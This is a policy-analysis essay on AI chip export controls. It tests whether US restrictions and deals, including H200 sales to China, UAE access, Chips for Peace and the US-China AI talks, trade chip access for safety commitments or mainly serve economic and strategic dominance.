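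The location of a developer's headquarters is a crude indicator of its intentions or how careful it is. The D:5 list contains countries under US arms embargoes, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names Haiti, Cambodia and the Central African Republic among them. The United States has reasons not to sell weapons to these countries, but those reasons have nothing to do with reckless AI development. The list also doesn't cover careless developers based in London or San Francisco.

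The Chinese state's power over Chinese companies is a better argument for using nationality, because a company's good conduct would not stop the state from taking its models. If Washington fears that the state would use those models to engineer a pandemic, the control could be safety-motivated even though it targets a country, but if Washington fears that China's army would become as capable as America's, the control is meant to preserve a lead.

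BIS could still consider conduct when it decides on licences, because it reviews applications under the remote-access rule case by case. It could ask how a Chinese developer tests its models, for example, or quickly approve a data centre that serves a Cambodian hospital. But according to Legal 500, the rule leaves unresolved which factors BIS will consider.

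## Is access offered in exchange for safety commitments?

The exchange test is whether the controlling state offers access to chips in return for safety commitments. For example, a foreign developer might promise to test its models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them, or a foreign government might agree to cap the size of training runs. A state that fears a catastrophe wants such commitments and can offer access to chips to get them.

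A state can also ask for other things:

- Security against diversion, meaning assurances that the chips will stay with the approved buyer.
- Money or political alignment, such as a share of the sale price, investment in the controlling state, or a promise to stop buying from its rival.

Of the conditions a state can attach to chip access, only safety commitments are direct evidence of a safety motive. Assurances against diversion serve safety if the state fears what others would build with the chips, and dominance if it fears that others would catch up. Demands for money or political alignment have nothing to do with how dangerous a model is. Many deals combine all these conditions, so it helps to ask which ones the state insists on and which it never raises.

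### The nuclear bargain

The usual model for such an exchange is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Nearly every country has joined it. Under Articles II and III, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits countries that already have this technology to helping them obtain it. Article VI requires all members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and disarmament.

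The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty passes the exchange test because countries get civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Many of these countries complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. Article VI requires negotiations on disarmament but sets no deadline, and more than half a century later all five nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons and are modernising them. They can reply that the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the duty is to conclude the negotiations as well as to hold them. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

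The bargain also weakened when the United States sought an exception for a country it wanted as a strategic partner. India never signed the NPT and has tested nuclear weapons, but in 2008 the United States persuaded the other main suppliers to let India buy civilian nuclear technology. India opened its civilian reactors to inspection and maintained its moratorium on tests, but it kept its weapons. Critics thought the deal showed other countries that alignment with Washington could replace a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

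Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%, so a nuclear supplier can provide fuel that can't be used in a bomb unless it is enriched much further. Chip suppliers lack this advantage, because a cluster of chips that trains a medical model could also train a dangerous one. A state that exchanges chips for safety commitments therefore has to keep checking how the buyer uses the chips.

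### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adapts the nuclear bargain to AI. The title recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Countries that joined the arrangement would make three commitments:

1. They would regulate the most advanced AI within their own borders, using common standards aimed at catastrophic risks.
2. The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. Recipients might choose subsidised use of models, computing power reserved for running them, help with building local capacity, or cash.
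3. They would stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, through export controls on chips and cloud computing, protection of model weights, and perhaps controls inside the chips.

The shared benefits compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the export controls give countries a reason to join and stay. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

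The proposal clearly passes the exchange test, since a country gets access by regulating dangerous AI. It does nearly as well on the threshold test, because each government could treat models without dangerous capabilities as it liked. Export controls would still keep general-purpose chips from non-members with harmless plans, but most of those countries could escape the controls by joining.

*Chips for Peace* is more even-handed on the own-developer test than the NPT, which sets different rules for nuclear powers and everyone else. The United States would have to hold OpenAI and Anthropic to the same standards as foreign companies. However, each government would enforce the standards at home, and O'Keefe acknowledges that some might be lenient towards their leading companies or find it hard to regulate AI they are developing themselves. The most powerful members would therefore have a duty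 that others could not easily enforce, as they do under Article VI of the NPT.

The authority test gives a mixed result. An intergovernmental body would issue the standards and could send inspectors, and members would review each other. But the United States and a few allies would control the supply of chips. O'Keefe suggests the arrangement could begin much like COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated export controls during the Cold War. He expects members may later want procedures to restrain the most powerful among them. Until they had such procedures, Washington could unilaterally cut off another member.

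O'Keefe also wants the United States to lead, and he presents shared prosperity partly as an alternative to Chinese development programmes. How the arrangement treated China would show which aim mattered more. He leaves open whether only democracies could join, but warns that if China succeeds in building its own chip industry, excluding it would seriously weaken the arrangement. If members refused to admit China no matter what safety rules it accepted, the country whose developers most worry Washington could not gain access by making safety commitments.

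He also points out that a country could join, collect its chips and then leave. Renting out computing power would reduce this risk, because the supplier could cut off a customer who broke the rules. But it would also make members more dependent on whoever ran the data centres, so the safest way to provide access may also give the supplier the most power.

### What the United States asked for the H200

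President Trump allowed sales of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip to China "in exchange for a 25% fee", according to JD Supra. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as a tariff when the chips, most of which come from Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China. Brookings notes that some commentators still consider the fee an illegal charge for a licence. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* gives the fee as 15%, which matches an earlier deal, from August 2025, for the weaker H20.

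Trump gave economic reasons for the policy, saying it would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem while protecting national security.

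BIS set out the licence conditions in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists them along with the tariff, and Baker McKenzie adds that exporters must also have safeguards on remote access. Each condition protects something different:

| Term of the sale | What the United States gets |
|---|---|
| 25% tariff | Revenue |
| Shipments to China no more than half of those to US customers, with no loss of production capacity for Americans | Chips for American buyers |
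| Independent testing of the chips in the United States | Assurance about their performance and security |
| Screening of customers and safeguards on remote access | Protection against diversion and forbidden uses |

None of these terms requires a Chinese developer to test its models, protect their weights or limit what it trains. BIS could have added such a condition in much the same form as the existing ones, since the buyer must already adopt procedures for screening its customers. A promise to test models would be hard to verify in China, as a promise to screen customers already is.

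*Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the two companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. None had shipped by 11 May, according to the House committee's records.

Tencent and a subsidiary received approval for 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. If the Nvidia chips were all H200s and the AMD chips all MI325Xs, their combined TPP would be about 2.8 billion, some 230 times the level above which the November 2026 rule requires a licence for remote access. If all 150,000 were H200s, it would be about 200 times that level. At 40% of their peak speed, the mixed chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's AI safety law, in about 17 days. Combining two manufacturers' chips in one run would be difficult,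 but the 75,000 H200s alone could complete it in about 39 days.

The approvals also cast doubt on how carefully BIS guarded against military use. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military since January 2025. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, former White House official Chris McGuire questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review. Nvidia said the process took more than half a year and that the licences set strict conditions and limited volumes.

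Some chips did ship after May. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped. A 25% tariff on the full amount would have raised $600 million. Beijing was restricting imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At about $30,000 each, roughly what an H100 cost in 2025, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips, so either Nvidia recorded most of the 600,000 in other quarters, it had not yet sold them, or one of the figures is wrong.

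Washington set terms for selling the H200 to China but did not require safety commitments. This is stronger evidence against a safety motive than a refusal to sell would be. A government might refuse because it thinks Chinese developers would be too dangerous with the chips, whatever they promised. Once it has decided to sell, it can ask for safety commitments with little to lose except some buyers. The terms fit a commercial motive at least as well as a wish for dominance, although the limit tied to American purchases was designed to keep American buyers ahead.

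### What the United Arab Emirates gave

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gets better terms than most countries that need licences. Legal 500 explains that BIS amended its country groups in the UAE's favour in July 2026 and kept this treatment in November. Most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE still require a licence, but applications have a presumption of approval. No licence is needed when the recipient and all the users are on a list of approved organisations.

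Washington had announced what it expected in return more than a year earlier. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the White House said the UAE had promised to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion, and to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it was building at home. Two months before, the UAE had committed to investing $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. G42, the country's leading AI company, had already said it would phase out Chinese hardware so it could keep working with American suppliers.

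These promises cover diversion, money and alignment. Some safety commitments were made too, but by companies rather than governments. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies gave the US and UAE governments assurances about secure and responsible AI. G42 also signed voluntary commitments on frontier model safety at a summit in Seoul that year. Neither was among the main terms the White House announced in 2025, so they are weak evidence that Washington gave the UAE access in exchange for safety.

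In the November 2026 rule, the United States insists that foreign data centres get a licence before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to Legal 500, the UAE's privileges do not override the new controls on data centres, so Emirati data centres face the same requirement. The requirement does not restrict which models their other customers train.

Some American advisers want the partnership to preserve the US lead over the UAE as well. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended continuing to build secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the United States in AI computing power. A limit set for that purpose would be dominance-motivated even if the two countries accepted every safety rule Washington proposed.

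President Biden's Diffusion Rule had included a more general offer. Governments could double their countries' caps on chips by signing agreements with Washington that aligned their policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Any country under a cap could have tried to negotiate an agreement, so the offer depended less on a personal relationship with the president. But the main terms again concerned security and alignment with US policy, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule before anyone could test the offer.

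### The American AI exports programme

The Trump administration also subsidises access. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign customers. A package includes chips, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity measures and applications for fields such as healthcare or farming. If the government selects a package, the companies can get help from American diplomats and federal lenders.

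The order's programme is a clear case of seeking dominance through sales. Its stated aims are to spread American technology, standards and ways of governing AI, reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries, and secure continued American technological dominance. The order requires the packages to comply with export controls, but it does not require customers' governments to accept limits on dangerous AI.

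Supporters could argue that the order still makes the world safer, because customers would get American models with safeguards instead of Chinese ones that anyone can modify. That may be true of customers who use only what is in the package, but those who own American chips can usually run Chinese models on them, and the order leaves them free to train their own models. A government that relied on the safeguards would have a reason to ask customers to keep them in place.

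Access to American technology can also serve wider diplomatic aims. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates Israel and Qatar joining Pax Silica within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Bringing the two countries together may be good for peace in the Middle East, but that is a different goal from preventing dangerous AI.

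### Chips and the talks with China

An exchange of chips for safety commitments would matter most with China. The United States has already used chip controls to bargain with China, but its aim was to get China to export more rare earths. During the trade talks, other administration officials insisted that the controls on Nvidia's H20 were not up for discussion. In July 2025, after the administration said it would let sales resume, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the controls "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025).

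The US and Chinese governments first held formal talks about AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. After the May 2026 summit, Beijing confirmed that they would hold a new dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September they agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI) and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

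Chips were not part of the deal at the Xi-Trump summit. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said American negotiators had taken national-security export controls "off the table" in trade talks that week, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Neither government's initial summary of the summit mentioned the controls.

Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that American officials again said export controls were not negotiable, and BIS announced the remote-access rule just before Trump arrived in China. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security expected Chinese officials to bring up the controls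 anyway, because he considers the controls the main obstacle to China's progress in AI.

The main result on AI from the US-China talks was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it. Bessent announced this on American television on 20 November, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it was not in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that President Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. The understanding extends a narrower one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

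No public account links the understanding to chips. In the same interview, Bessent said that the United States was tightening access to advanced chips and that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The United States was therefore discussing safety with China while restricting China's access to chips, without offering to relax the restrictions in return for safety commitments.

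A government worried about catastrophe could have good reasons not to offer chip access in exchange for safety commitments. It might think Nvidia's best chips are too dangerous to trade for a promise it cannot verify. It might also fear that China would hold up talks on emergencies to win concessions on chips. These reasons are less convincing because Washington has traded chips with China before. Given its denials in 2025, its statements in 2026 also do not rule out a private offer.

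### Are chips a good bargaining chip?

Chatham House, a London research institute, argued in an April 2026 commentary that access to chips is not offered in exchange for safety commitments. It criticised both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to withhold or trade. But it mostly argued that chips will not remain a choke point, because smugglers get around the controls, developers such as DeepSeek find ways to do more with less computing power, and countries benefit from using AI throughout their economies, which often takes only small models.

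It recommends several layers of control instead, including limits on the computing power available for training, restrictions on how people can use finished models, and checks on who rents computing power. It wants allied countries to build these layers together, partly because Washington's policy changes too often for them to plan around it. This unpredictability also makes access to American chips a weak bargaining tool, because a government that gave up something permanent in return could lose that access under the next administration, or under the same one a few months later.

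The case for bargaining is that a rival has little reason to accept limits if it gets nothing for them. A simple calculation shows how this argument and Chatham House's fit together. Suppose that access is worth *A* to the rival, that the rival expects to keep it with probability *p*, and that the limits would cost it *L* after allowing for any safety it gains. It has a reason to agree only if

*p* × *A* > *L*

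If access is worth 100 to the rival and it would lose 60 by accepting the limits, it should agree when it is 80% confident of keeping its access, which gives that access an expected value of 80, but not when it is only 50% confident. Smuggling, better algorithms and Chinese chips reduce *A*, while sudden changes of policy reduce *p*. If Washington refuses to discuss access at all, the expected value of access is zero, and the rival will accept only limits that it would want anyway. The understanding in Shenzhen may be an example, since neither government is likely to want a machine to start a war on its own.

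It is uncertain how much China would concede for American chips. The Korea Times cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's market for AI servers would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200 also suggests that it would not concede much for older chips. But Chinese companies wanted restricted chips enough to rent them abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures when Washington moved to stop them. The newest chips would probably be worth more to China, but a cautious American government would least want to hand those over.

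Washington could make an offer more credible and less risky by providing access in stages. For example, it could let Chinese companies rent a limited amount of computing power in a third country, then raise the limit each year if inspectors confirmed that the companies' laboratories were following agreed safety rules. If either side broke the agreement, the other would lose only one stage. BIS already reviews applications under the November 2026 rule case by case, so it could try this on a small scale without new legislation.

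Besides chips, the United States could offer China limits on American AI developers. In Cold War arms-control treaties, Washington and Moscow exchanged limits for limits, and neither had to supply the other with weapons. American companies lead in AI, so a binding limit on what they train might be worth more to Beijing than a shipment of H200s. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill comes closest to combining the two offers, because it would restrain construction at home and allow exports to countries with their own safeguards. By early December 2026, the Trump administration had not publicly offered China either chips or limits on American developers in return for safety commitments.
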